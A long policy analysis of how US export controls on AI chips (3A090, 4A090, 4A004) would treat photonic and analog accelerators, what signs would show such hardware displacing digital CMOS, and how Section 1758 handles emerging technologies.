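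This choice decides the outcome for a chip that performs 250 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 2000 at 8 bits but 1500 at 6 bits, which is below every threshold in the entry. The control list already has a rule for a similar problem in equipment that converts analog signals to digital data. That rule uses the number of bits in the converter's output, and expressly not the "effective" number left after noise. BIS could apply the same rule to AI chips. It would be easy to check but would overstate what a noisy chip can do.

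The number of operations is equally hard to determine. Under 3A090, exporters must assume the highest rate in the manufacturer's literature. By that rule, the headline rate of about 4,550 trillion operations per second for ACCEL, Tsinghua's image-sorting chip, would give a TPP of 36,400 at 8 bits, more than twice the H200's. The stricter rate that Chen and colleagues published would give 2,400, but an official couldn't tell from either figure that the chip can't run a language model.

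### Two chips under the rules

A data center chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8000. If it counts as digital, it exceeds the main threshold no matter which factory made it.

A smaller chip with 250 trillion operations per second has a TPP of 2000, and its classification depends on its density. If it has 100 square millimeters of non-planar silicon, its density is 20 and 3A090.a covers it. Its designer would have to spread the same performance over more than 625 square millimeters of non-planar silicon to escape both tiers, which would be expensive.

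If all the dies are planar, the divisor is zero and the density is undefined. An official could argue that it is infinitely high, and an exporter could argue that the test doesn't apply. The entry doesn't clearly support either reading. This hardly mattered when BIS wrote the formula, because planar digital chips were too slow. Google's first tensor processing unit, a 28-nanometer chip from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 736. An optical or analog chip could be the first planar device for which the ambiguity matters.

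Suppose the optical grid in a hybrid chip does nearly all the computing and a non-planar control die takes up 20 square millimeters. The formula divides the whole chip's TPP by the area of the control die alone, which gives a density of 100. If the designer moves the controller to a planar 28-nanometer process, the formula no longer gives a density. The rules would therefore treat the version that needs an advanced foundry as highly sensitive, but might let through an equally fast version that a mature fab can make.

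| Chip for data centers | TPP | Non-planar area | Density | Result, if the chip counts as digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 8000 | Any | Not needed | 3A090.a |
| 250 trillion, all non-planar | 2000 | 100 mm² | 20 | 3A090.a |
| 250 trillion, optics with non-planar controller | 2000 | 20 mm² | 100 | 3A090.a |
| 250 trillion, optics with planar controller | 2000 | 0 | Undefined | Unclear |
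| Lightmatter's Envise, counted at 16 bits | 1048 | Not needed | Not needed | Below every threshold |

Envise, one of the most capable photonic processors described in a scientific journal, is too slow to be covered by the entry even on the broadest reading, so the gap does not yet exempt much. It would begin to matter with a chip only about one and a half times as fast.

The same gap could weaken the memory controls. Paragraph 3A090.c restricts high-bandwidth memory for China, but it excludes memory that shares a package with a processor when processing is the package's main function. This makes sense for a GPU, because the processor's classification determines whether the package is controlled. But if a photonic accelerator fell outside 3A090.a, the memory in its package could go to China with it.

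### What the foundry has to assume

Packaging companies, like foundries, face a presumption that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. The rule puts the burden on these companies because a customer could misstate what a chip does. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that contracts may prevent a foundry from examining the design, and that performance is hard to judge from a design file. The bureau chose the node and the number of transistors because companies in the supply chain can verify both.

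An approved or authorized designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, a foundry that packages the chip itself, or an approved packaging company, can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the 2028 limit is not specified).

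The November rule closed the transistor-count routes to designers whose location or ultimate parent is in China, another country of concern or one of the five newly added countries. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of those routes, according to the South Korean trade newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The article reports that 24 packaging companies are approved, six of them Korean. The designer route will also narrow after December 31, when a firm can count as an authorized designer only if it has applied for approval, and then for no more than 180 days. An April 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline to that date.

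Whether the present rules would catch a photonic accelerator depends on its controller. If a Shanghai company ordered a 12-nanometer controller from a foundry in Taiwan, the foundry would have to presume it was an AI chip, and since November it has not been able to clear such an order by counting transistors. The presumption would not apply to a 28-nanometer controller, like the one in Lightelligence's PACE, or to the optical die. Some planar processes are more advanced than 28 nanometers, including an 18-nanometer one developed by STMicroelectronics and Samsung with built-in phase-change memory, which analog processors can use.

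The transistor count is also a poor measure of what a hybrid chip can do. Lightmatter puts Envise at 50 billion transistors, well over the limit, although its TPP is below every threshold. An optical processor with far fewer transistors could be much faster. BIS chose a measure that foundries can check, and it works for digital chips because more transistors usually mean more computing, but that relationship doesn't hold for chips that compute with light.

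### Many small chips

Four chips with a TPP of 2000 each can do as much arithmetic as one with 8000, though they need more links and waste more time exchanging data. If a manufacturer puts all four dies in one package and sells it as one integrated circuit, their TPPs are added together, and 3A090.a applies to the total of 8000. If it mounts four separately packaged chips on a circuit board, 4A090 applies the main threshold to each chip separately, so even a board with a hundred of them would contain no chip above it.

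The density test normally catches small advanced chips, because they are dense. The test has no clear result for planar chips, so a large cluster of them might fall outside both 3A090 and 4A090.

The November rule on data centers does add chips together. It sets a combined limit of 12 million TPP for the Chinese companies that use one data center or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H200s, or 6,000 chips with a TPP of 2000. But as Morrison Foerster explain, the control covers items classified in 3A090 and 4A090 and in related entries that refer to them. A data center in Malaysia with 100,000 planar optical chips might have 200 million TPP, as much as 12,600 H200s, and none of it would count if the chips fell outside those entries. Renting out the machines would then probably fall under the older US position that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the export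 rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's briefing, traces that position to a 2009 opinion.

Another control restricts the supply of parts for supercomputers in China and other arms-embargoed countries, even if the parts are not listed as AI chips. But it defines a supercomputer by its speed at 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic and by the space it fills. In an optical cluster that multiplies 8-bit numbers, only the ordinary processors would count toward that speed.

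### The entry that already names optical computers

4A004 does not depend on TPP. *Category 4*, a copy of the list's computer chapter from 2001, includes "systolic array computers," "neural computers" and "optical computers," along with components specially designed for them, and 4A004 still covers the same three types of computer. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, has the same entry, so it also appears in British and EU law. This matters for European firms such as Lumai and Q.ANT because 3A090 is an American control that most allies have not copied.

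Exporters need a license to send a 4A004 computer to China, Russia and most other countries outside the main group of US allies. Shipments to most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia don't need one, but shipments to Taiwan and Israel do. An exception for shipments worth up to $5,000 doesn't apply to China. There is no minimum speed, so the license requirement covers even a very slow optical computer.

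A modern photonic accelerator still might not qualify. The list defines an optical computer as one that represents data with light and does its logic with elements "based on directly coupled optical devices." This describes machines researchers hoped to build in the 1980s, in which light would switch light. Bell Labs demonstrated a small one in 1990. Envise and Microsoft's optical machine represent data with light, but they return to electronics after each round of multiplication and use electronic circuits for logic. BIS could argue that the elements inside an optical grid are directly coupled to one another and that multiplying counts as logic. An exporter could answer that a grid which only multiplies contains no logic elements. The wording seems to favor the exporter, but BIS would decide if asked for a formal classification.

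Neural computers raise a similar problem. The definition requires hardware that can "modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" on the basis of earlier data. Intel's Loihi 2 comes close to meeting it because it can change its connections as it runs. IBM's NorthPole loads weights learned on another computer, so it probably falls outside the definition, as would most analog inference chips. The case for treating an analog chip as exempt would be much weaker if the chip learned its own weights.

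The most instructive of the three is the systolic array, which in engineering means a grid of simple units that pass data to their neighbors in a steady rhythm. Google built its first tensor processing unit around one, and that chip helped start the market for specialized AI hardware. But the export list defines a systolic array computer as one whose data flow is "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user." Google's chip doesn't work that way, so the entry didn't cover it, even though systolic arrays had been on the list for more than a decade when the chip appeared. When the US government decided to control AI chips in 2022, it wrote a new entry.

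An entry for hybrid computers, which combine analog and digital parts, is also outdated. In 2001 it covered machines with at least 32 converter channels and a resolution of 14 bits plus a sign bit, at 200,000 conversions per second. The same thresholds now appear in 4A994, a much weaker entry that requires a license for only a few countries, not including China. AI accelerators often use converters of about 8 bits, so the entry would not cover a machine with that resolution even if it had thousands of channels and ran a thousand times faster.

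These cases suggest that officials can guess the right category years ahead and still get the mechanism wrong. A definition based on what a machine achieves would probably have lasted longer, provided that someone kept the numbers up to date. BIS has since replaced the 2001 speed limit for digital computers, and its newer entry for quantum computers is based on qubit counts and error rates, but 4A004 contained no number to prompt a review. Early controls can still be useful, since 4A004 gives BIS a legal starting point that it shares with allies, and revising a definition is easier than winning agreement on a new entry.

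### Closing the gaps without catching everything

BIS could restore its 2022 wording on analog and optical units, which would settle both the meaning of "digital" and the number of bits. Companies have already worked under that wording. Its weakness is how it counts operations, because optical units can perform an enormous number of nominal multiplications that nobody needs.

TPP can greatly overstate the computing power of an optical device. A lens, for example, naturally performs a Fourier transform, which splits an image into its spatial frequencies. If the transform is counted as a full grid of multiplications, a million-pixel image takes a trillion steps. An optical instrument that transformed a thousand such images a second would therefore have a TPP of 16,000 at 8 bits, about the same as an H200. A digital computer could do the same work with only about 0.1 trillion operations per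 second by using the standard shortcut, the fast Fourier transform. The exemption for products outside data centers would not cover the instrument, because it applies only below a TPP of 4800.

One remedy would be to count only multiplications by weights that the user can set independently. This would exclude a lens and ACCEL's etched plates but include the grids in PACE and Envise. A designer might try to evade the rule by permanently fixing the weights of one useful AI model in the hardware, but the buyer could then run only that model.

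The density test needs a different fix. If BIS counted the area of planar dies, the test would favor photonic chips, whose components are large. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2000 and 700 square millimeters of silicon would have a density of 2.9, too low for either tier. BIS could more simply state that any data center chip with a TPP of 1600 or more meets the density test if it has no non-planar logic. Few planar digital chips reach that TPP, so the change would burden few existing products.

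Extending the foundry presumption to 28 nanometers would be far more disruptive. Mature fabs serve thousands of firms that have never dealt with AI controls. After the October 2022 rule, one commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that companies without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade. Another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of parts and other items. BIS disputed that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it narrowed one of the broadest provisions. It replaced a general reference to items that met the performance limits with references to specific paragraphs in nine entries.

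A foundry could instead count optical parts, much as it now counts transistors. A 128-by-128 grid has 16,384 adjustable weights, while a typical telecom transceiver has a handful of modulators. A threshold of a few thousand parts would exclude most telecom chips, and a foundry could check the count from the layout if its contract allowed. Large optical switches, which route signals in data centers and networks, can also contain thousands of adjustable elements and would need an exemption.

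For a single product, BIS can also write to the company and require a license immediately, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022, before the first general rule came out. This works for an American firm that BIS already knows about. It is less useful against a Chinese designer that spreads its orders among several foreign foundries, because those foundries need a rule they can apply themselves. The changes to 3A090 would impose little burden now, while almost no optical product is fast enough to be affected. A wider duty on mature foundries would burden them immediately, so the case for it depends much more on evidence that such products are coming.

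## Signs that a rival technology is displacing digital CMOS

A post-CMOS processor would have to pass through several stages before it took over a large share of AI work, and most of them leave some public trace. Researchers publish a record result, an outside body tests the machine, programmers get usable software, a foundry starts volume production, a hyperscaler buys the product twice, and someone trains a frontier model on it. A government can choose such events in advance as signposts, which are observations that would change its estimate of the chance of displacement. The early events give years of warning but usually don't lead to displacement, and the later, more reliable ones leave little time to act.

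### Laboratory records and independent tests

Laboratory results can come ten years or more before a product, and they are easy to follow because researchers want to publish them. But they are the least reliable sign, because a headline speed usually describes one operation on a small device, under conditions that its designers chose. The reported speed of ACCEL, Tsinghua's image-sorting chip, fell by a factor of 15 when its designers counted operations more strictly. Better measures are the size of the largest model a machine has run, the share of the arithmetic that the new hardware did, and the power that the whole system drew, including converters and memory. Lumai's optical server runs a large model, a Llama with 70 billion weights, but digital processors do part of the work.

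Independent benchmarks are harder to game than a company's own tests. The best known is MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs several times a year. In its main division, every entrant runs the same model and must reach a set fraction of the reference accuracy, usually at least 99 percent. MLPerf times the whole system, so fast multiplication won't improve an optical chip's score if its converters or memory are the bottleneck. MLCommons also labels each machine as available to customers, a preview or a research system, and this label matters almost as much as the score.

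No photonic or analog processor had posted an MLPerf result on a large language model by the end of 2025. The first independent figures for an optical server may come from the British laboratory that agreed in November 2026 to test Lumai's machines. Even a good score doesn't guarantee commercial success, though. Graphcore, a British designer of digital AI chips, posted competitive MLPerf training results in 2021, but SoftBank bought the company three years later, reportedly for less than its investors had put in.

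### Software that outsiders can use

AI developers write their models in frameworks such as PyTorch, and a compiler translates them into instructions for a particular chip. For a new processor, an analyst can check how many standard PyTorch operations run on it unchanged, how long it takes to get a newly released open model working on it, and how many people outside the company developing the processor contribute code. Public code repositories contain most of this information.

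Software for a new kind of chip can appear years before there is much demand for the chip. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for general programming on GPUs, in 2007, five years before AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two GPUs, led AI researchers to switch to them. But a software kit is cheap to publish, so false alarms are common. IBM has offered a PyTorch-based toolkit for simulating analog memory chips since about 2020, and Intel has had an open framework for its neuromorphic chips since 2021. Neither technology has moved into AI data centers on any scale.

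Q.ANT released an open-source kit for its photonic processors in September 2026. The kit has C and Python interfaces and a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor, according to the company's announcement in Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. In November, Q.ANT paired its newest processor with an AMD GPU to run a language model. The optical part performed Fourier transforms that replaced a compute-intensive attention layer. This changes the model, so developers can't simply move an existing one to the new hardware. Google researchers tried a similar substitution on ordinary hardware in 2021 and gained speed but lost some accuracy.

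Lightelligence, the Shanghai company behind the PACE processors, calls immature software the main obstacle to its next product. In the draft prospectus for its April 2026 stock market listing, the company says that the available software is limited and that few developers know the technology. It has little reason to exaggerate this problem to potential investors.

### Photonic chips already in mass production

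A foundry design kit is a library of tested components and layout rules that lets outside customers design chips for that foundry's process. Kits for silicon photonics have existed for more than a decade because telecom firms use them, so a kit alone is weak evidence that photonics is displacing digital CMOS. A kit that included large grids of multipliers and guaranteed analog precision would be stronger evidence. The next sign would be volume production, which an analyst can follow through foundries' quarterly reports, customers' filings and laboratories that take products apart.

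Photonics is most likely to cause a false alarm here, because foundries already make photonic chips by the million. The Israeli foundry Tower and the US chip designer Marvell had shipped more than five million by June 2026 (Photonics Online, *Tower Semiconductor And Marvell Ship Over Five Million Coherent Photonic ICs*). These chips carry data between and within data centers and do no AI arithmetic. In September, Tower began high-volume shipments of another chip for data links, for the Israeli firm NewPhotonics (Semiconductor Today, *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs*). The Taiwanese foundry UMC has also reached mass production of silicon photonics with its customer SILITH (Design & Reuse, *SILITH and UMC Achieve Mass Production Milestone for Silicon Photonics*).

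The links are also moving closer to the processor. Near-package optics place the optical part on the circuit board beside the processor's package, and co-packaged optics put it inside the package. DIGITIMES's *Innolight starts US NPO pilot production with Tower for AI optical interconnects* (2026) reports that Tower's California factory has begun early production of a near-package product for Innolight, a Chinese maker of optical links. Intel is offering to supply the lasers from its own factory, which it claims is the only one able to supply them in high volume on 12-inch wafers (Hsiao, *Intel says it is the only high-volume fab for 12-inch InP silicon*, 2026). Lightmatter, which built the Envise photonic processor, brought only links and lasers to an industry summit in October, according to Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026).

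Growth in silicon photonics as a whole should hardly change the estimate, because data centers would want faster links whether or not optical computing succeeded. That growth may help optical processors a little by making lasers and packaging cheaper, but it also makes large groups of GPUs work better. Volume production of optical dies that compute would be a more useful sign. An analyst could usually identify these dies by counting their adjustable parts, as a foundry might, though large optical switches would be hard to tell from processors. A laboratory switch from the quantum computing company PsiQuantum has eight ports, while Google's switches, which use moving mirrors, have 136 (Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*).

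Lightelligence sells both links and processors, so its accounts allow a direct comparison.

| Revenue, million yuan | Optical links | Optical computing | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 38.2 | 100% |
| 2024 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 22% |
| 2025 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 21% |
| First half of 2026 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 24% |

The first three rows come from the prospectus and the last from 葛 (2026), in *光电混合算力商业化驶入深水区 曦智科技配售新H股提前扩大布局*. The 2023 figure is less impressive than it looks, because 33.6 million of it paid for development services, mostly for research. The company began in optical computing and added links because, according to the prospectus, the industry is not yet mature enough for large-scale optical computing. Sales of computing products have grown quickly since 2024, and computing revenue grew slightly faster than link revenue in the first half of 2026, but from a very low base.

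The prospectus also quotes estimates from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which put China's 2025 market for optical links within tightly connected groups of processors at 5.7 billion yuan, about 90 times its market for optical computing. Frost & Sullivan forecasts that in 2030 the market for these links will be worth 180.5 billion yuan and the market for optical computing 1.5 billion, a ratio of more than 120. So even in a forecast that an optical computing company chose to show investors, sales of optical links grow faster than sales of optical computing.

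Lightelligence's next processor, PACE 3, is the one to watch. It has a 256-by-256 optical grid and is intended for language model inference. By December 2026, Lightelligence had sent the finished design to the factory (taped it out). In its prospectus, the company says it will provide samples to customers in the first half of 2027 and expects wider sales of the PACE line several years later.

### Money as a weak sign

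Investors have put large sums into other rivals too. EnCharge AI, which makes analog in-memory chips, raised more than $100 million in February 2025. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 to develop brain-inspired analog hardware, before it had a product. Snowcap Compute, a superconducting start-up, raised $23 million in June 2025. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, and they fund more companies during an AI boom, so these rounds are only slightly better evidence of displacement than laboratory records are.

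Share prices are also a poor sign of displacement. Lightelligence raised about HK$2.3 billion when it listed in April 2026, and its shares rose 384 percent on the first day to close at HK$886. That valued the company at $10.4 billion (Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut*), or roughly 700 times its 2025 revenue. In December it offered new shares at HK$198.50, less than a quarter of the first-day close. Anyone using the share price as a signpost would have sharply raised their estimate of the chance of displacement in April and lowered it again by December, although the main technical change in those months was progress on PACE 3.

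### Orders and trained models

A hyperscaler's first order for a new processor is often an experiment. A second, larger order is much better evidence of displacement because the buyer has already run the machines and paid for their power and repairs. It also helps to know how many processors the customer bought, whether they serve paying users, and whether the customer cut its GPU orders. Suppliers' filings often disclose large customers, though sometimes without naming them.

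No hyperscaler has publicly announced a repeat order for an optical or analog AI processor. The known buyers are much smaller. Q.ANT has a pilot with the German cloud company IONOS and plans to sell commercial systems in the second half of 2027. In 2025 Lightelligence made its first sales of optical computing hardware for commercial AI infrastructure, worth 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million), or roughly the price of a few dozen high-end GPUs. Frost & Sullivan estimates that optical chips made up less than 0.5 percent of China's AI inference chips that year.

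Large buyers can also keep new hardware secret. Google ran its first tensor processing units in its data centers for more than a year before it announced them in May 2016. If a hyperscaler designed its own photonic processor, the public might not learn about it until the company had placed its second order.

The last sign is a frontier model trained on the new hardware. Developers often disclose which chips they used, as Google does for its Gemini models. This sign would rarely be a false alarm, although a government could subsidize a single training run for prestige. It would give no advance warning, because displacement would already have begun. Nobody is close to training a frontier model this way. Many published demonstrations of optical training involve tiny networks. *Optical training of large-scale Transformers and deep neural networks with direct feedback alignment* (2024) describes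 a much larger one, a transformer with more than a billion weights, which Wang and colleagues trained while working with the French company LightOn. But electronics did part of the computation, and frontier models are far bigger.

This sign might never appear for some technologies. Analog memory and Lumai's optics suit inference much better than training, so either could take over most inference while GPUs still did all the training. A better final sign for them would be a leading developer serving a frontier model from the new hardware for several months at ordinary prices.

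| Sign | Rough lead time | False alarms | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory record | 10 years or more | Nearly always | Many, from photonic and analog teams |
| Independent test on a full model | 3 to 6 years | Often | Tests of Lumai's servers agreed; no MLPerf language model result by end of 2025 |
| Compiler and framework support | 3 to 8 years | Often | Partial: Q.ANT's kit, IBM's simulator; Lightelligence still building |
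| Volume production of computing dies | 2 to 5 years | Sometimes | Links only; PACE 3 samples due in 2027 |
| Repeat hyperscaler orders | 1 to 3 years | Seldom | None announced |
| Frontier model trained on it | None | Rarely | None |

The lead times are rough judgments, based partly on how GPUs and Google's chips spread. Those were digital CMOS chips that existing foundries could make, so a post-CMOS processor might well take longer. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035. Its prospectus describes its cards as a supplement to GPUs, which would still do the general computing, control and nonlinear steps.

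### How much a sign should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if displacement is coming / chance of the sign if it isn't).

To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of displacement within some period is 2 percent, or odds of 2 to 98, and that volume production of computing dies is four times as likely if displacement is coming as if it isn't. Seeing volume production would then raise the odds to 8 to 98, a chance of about 7.5 percent. If repeat hyperscaler orders are ten times as likely when displacement is coming, seeing those as well would raise the odds to 80 to 98, or about 45 percent. Displacement can therefore remain unlikely after one fairly good sign but seem almost as likely as not after a second.

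The 45 percent figure is too high because multiplying by 4 and then by 10 treats the two signs as independent. A hyperscaler can hardly place a large order for a chip that no factory makes in volume, so the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 technologies in the same position, 20 will displace CMOS. Of those 20, 80 percent reach volume production, compared with 20 percent of the other 980, which gives the ratio of four. Repeat orders go to 60 percent of the first group and 6 percent of the second, which gives the ratio of ten.

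| Technologies remaining | Will displace CMOS | Will not | Chance of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| With volume production | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| With orders too, if the signs are independent | 9.6 | 11.8 | 45% |
| With orders too, if orders only ever follow volume production | 12 | 58.8 | 17% |

In the last row, every technology with orders is also in volume production, so both signs together are only as strong as orders alone, a factor of 10 instead of 40. Real cases probably fall between the last two rows, unless something else drives both signs. For example, an investment boom could fund factories and orders at the same time, and the right answer could then be below 17 percent.

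The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If volume production should have started by a certain date and hasn't, the chance falls from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent on the same figures. This works only if someone wrote down the date beforehand, because otherwise a technology's supporters can always say it needs a few more years.

### What Western markets would not reveal

Most of these signs depend on the hardware passing through companies that publish accounts or foundries that cooperate with the United States. Lightelligence used to send its designs to what it calls leading foundries, most recently in June 2024. After the new US rules in late 2024, it moved later projects to Chinese foundries, which it says now largely meet its needs. According to the prospectus, the directors believe, on the advice of the company's lawyers, that its products and materials don't require US export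 licenses. Nearly all its revenue comes from China. An analyst would therefore learn very little about the company from foreign foundries' order books, American license applications or Western sales figures.

The company's progress is visible mainly because its Hong Kong listing required it to publish a prospectus. Huawei and China's state research institutes do not have to publish one.

Chinese buyers might also adopt a processor that nobody else wanted. They can't freely buy the best GPUs, so a photonic chip would only have to beat what they can get. The Next Web reports a $295 billion Chinese plan for a national network of data centers running largely on domestic chips by 2028. Such a program could place huge orders for a mediocre processor. Those orders would be weak evidence that the chip was about to displace GPUs worldwide, but they would still matter to US controls, which exist to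 limit how much AI computing China has. It therefore makes sense to estimate displacement inside China separately, with its own signposts.

Some of the evidence would be public but in Chinese, such as tenders, job advertisements and local government grants. The price of smuggled Nvidia chips is another possible clue, because the premium Chinese buyers pay should fall if they have found a good substitute. It could also fall because the United States approved more H200 sales or because Huawei's ordinary chips improved, so analysts would need to check for both.

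Classified programs are even harder to detect. An intelligence agency might fund a few superconducting machines for code-breaking at a cost no company would accept. So few machines wouldn't displace digital CMOS, but building them could solve engineering problems years before the public found out.

### Who watches for the signs

In the US government, watching for these signs is mainly the job of BIS's Emerging Technology Division. According to its page, *Emerging Technology Division*, it identifies technologies essential to national security and assesses their maturity, US leadership, supply chains and availability abroad. The division uses trade data and intelligence from all sources, so it has a better chance than outside analysts of seeing what is happening in China. The page also reproduces the government's 2026 list of critical technologies, whose 14 broad headings include "future computing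 technologies" but don't mention photonic or analog processors.

An outside panel, the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, is supposed to look five and ten years ahead. Under BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), it can have up to 50 members, who need high-level security clearances and receive neither pay nor travel expenses. It should meet at least every 120 days and costs the government an estimated $27,498 a year, including about a third of one employee's time. The agenda for its June 2026 meeting, in BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee* (2026), scheduled 15 minutes for the public part and encouraged participants to name emerging technologies "that are not currently controlled, but should be."

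BIS seems to have less outside technical advice than it did in 2025, when it had six technical committees, including one for electronics, computers and telecommunications, according to its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. BIS's current committee page lists only the emerging technology committee and one on deregulation, and it lists no upcoming meetings. Experts on photonic chips could still sit on the emerging technology committee, but they would share it with specialists in biotechnology, quantum computing and the other technologies it covers.

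GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report from Congress's audit agency, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but the part that writes rules and reviews licenses grew only from 217 to 218. BIS processed 53 percent more license applications in 2023 than in 2013. It had not made a long-term plan for its whole workforce since 2016. These figures leave out the expertise that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State contribute through an interagency group, the Emerging Technology Steering Committee.

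Congress may soon give BIS far more money, but mostly for work other than tracking new computing hardware. The bureau asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million (Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the request would raise enforcement from 299 positions to 669 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). It would also add 38 engineers and technical experts to the licensing side. According to the trade-law briefing *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, they would mainly support enforcement cases, partly as technical witnesses in criminal matters. BIS could assign a few of them to follow post-CMOS hardware at little extra cost.

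Outside government, an engineering group called the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems regularly reviews technologies beyond CMOS. Its reviews focus on whether devices work, so they could help more with spotting the early signs than with tracking orders inside China.

### Whether the warning would come in time

The time BIS needs to write a rule varies widely. It proposed controls on four marine toxins in May 2022 and finished them in January 2023, about eight months later. Its rule on software for designing genes took 11 months. Its rule on machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids) took 27 months from the first request for comments in September 2022. Allies may take longer or refuse. In January 2020 the United States put a temporary control on software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images, and then tried to get the Wassenaar countries to adopt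 it. Those countries never reached consensus, and the control expired three years later.

Volume production of computing dies would give perhaps two to five years of lead time, which is probably enough for a US rule even at the pace of the peptide rule, though allies might still be negotiating. Repeat orders from a hyperscaler would give only an estimated one to three years. If the buyer kept the orders secret for a year, as Google did with its first chips, and the rule then took 27 months, the total would be 39 months, longer than even the high end of that estimate. BIS can act much faster in an emergency, as it did when it sent Nvidia a letter in 2022, but a letter applies only to the company that receives it.

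This makes production the most important sign to watch. Lightelligence has promised PACE 3 samples by mid-2027, and Q.ANT plans to sell commercial systems by the end of that year. If both companies deliver and customers reorder, the estimate should rise, though by less than one would probably expect from the headlines.

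## How US law tries to control technologies before they have a market

BIS would not need a new law to restrict a photonic or analog processor that it expected to reach the market. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security and to control their export. But BIS has used this authority mainly for items that US allies had already agreed to control, and it relied on other powers when it restricted AI chips in 2022.

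Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's briefing, traces Section 1758 to a dispute over a bill that would have let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) review American companies' joint ventures abroad. CFIUS screens foreign investments for security risks, and the bill's sponsors worried that such ventures could give away valuable know-how. Critics objected that the plan would burden many harmless deals and still miss a company that sold the same know-how. Congress gave the task to the export control system instead. BIS already had the power to control new technologies, so Section 1758 mainly required it to use that power.

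### The steps in the statute

The president has to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. The agencies look for technologies that are "essential to the national security" and that the main control lists don't already cover. They must draw on public information, intelligence, advice from BIS's outside committees and what CFIUS has learned from reviewing deals. CFIUS might, for example, be the first to notice a Chinese investor trying to buy into a photonics start-up.

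The agencies then have to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how export controls might affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. None of these factors alone rules out controls. The government can control something that foreign firms also make, for example, but it has to consider what that would achieve. The process must also include a public comment period.

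Commerce chooses how strict the control will be, but it must at least require a license for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It doesn't have to require a license when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, an exception that could matter for AI hardware. Commerce may still require one, but Congress was more concerned with the know-how for making a processor than with finished processors.

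The State Department must also propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regime, which for computers is the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the regime hasn't added it within three years, the US agency in charge may decide whether to keep controlling it alone.

The law defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational." According to *David Hanke Testimony* (Hanke, 2021), its drafters used "foundational" for mature technologies that export officials had downgraded as less sensitive but in which American firms still had important know-how. On that reading, a photonic processor would be emerging, and some of the older machines used to make it would be foundational.

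### What BIS has done with it

In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public which emerging technologies it should examine. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. Several included computing hardware: "AI chipsets," systems-on-chip, stacked memory, "memory-centric logic" and quantum computing. The list did not name photonic or superconducting processors, but memory-centric logic could include analog chips that compute inside memory.

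The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not ask about foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after the law passed. In *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), it gave chipmaking equipment and lasers as examples and asked whether to include the tools for making and testing a technology.

By June 2021 neither call had produced a finished list. In a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Rafaelof (2021) concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities." BIS had received 246 responses to its first call, but its emerging technology committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020. Rafaelof argued that the delay also weakened CFIUS, because investors must report some deals involving listed technologies. Lawyers who spoke to Export Compliance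 Daily (2021) disagreed, saying CFIUS was still catching unreported deals, especially in semiconductors.

BIS replied that the law never required separate lists, and the statute supports this. Pelter (2021), then the bureau's acting head, told the commission in *Jeremy Pelter Testimony* that new technologies go on the ordinary control list and that BIS had already added 37. But that list doesn't show which entries came from Section 1758, so outsiders have to reconstruct the record from individual rules.

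In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational," because doing so had sometimes delayed controls. It now calls both kinds "Section 1758 technologies." *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed BIS rule on marine toxins, shows why the sorting was difficult. The toxins occur in nature, so they are hardly emerging, but the methods for making and purifying them are new. Photonic computing would have raised the same problem, since telecom firms have used photonic chips for years.

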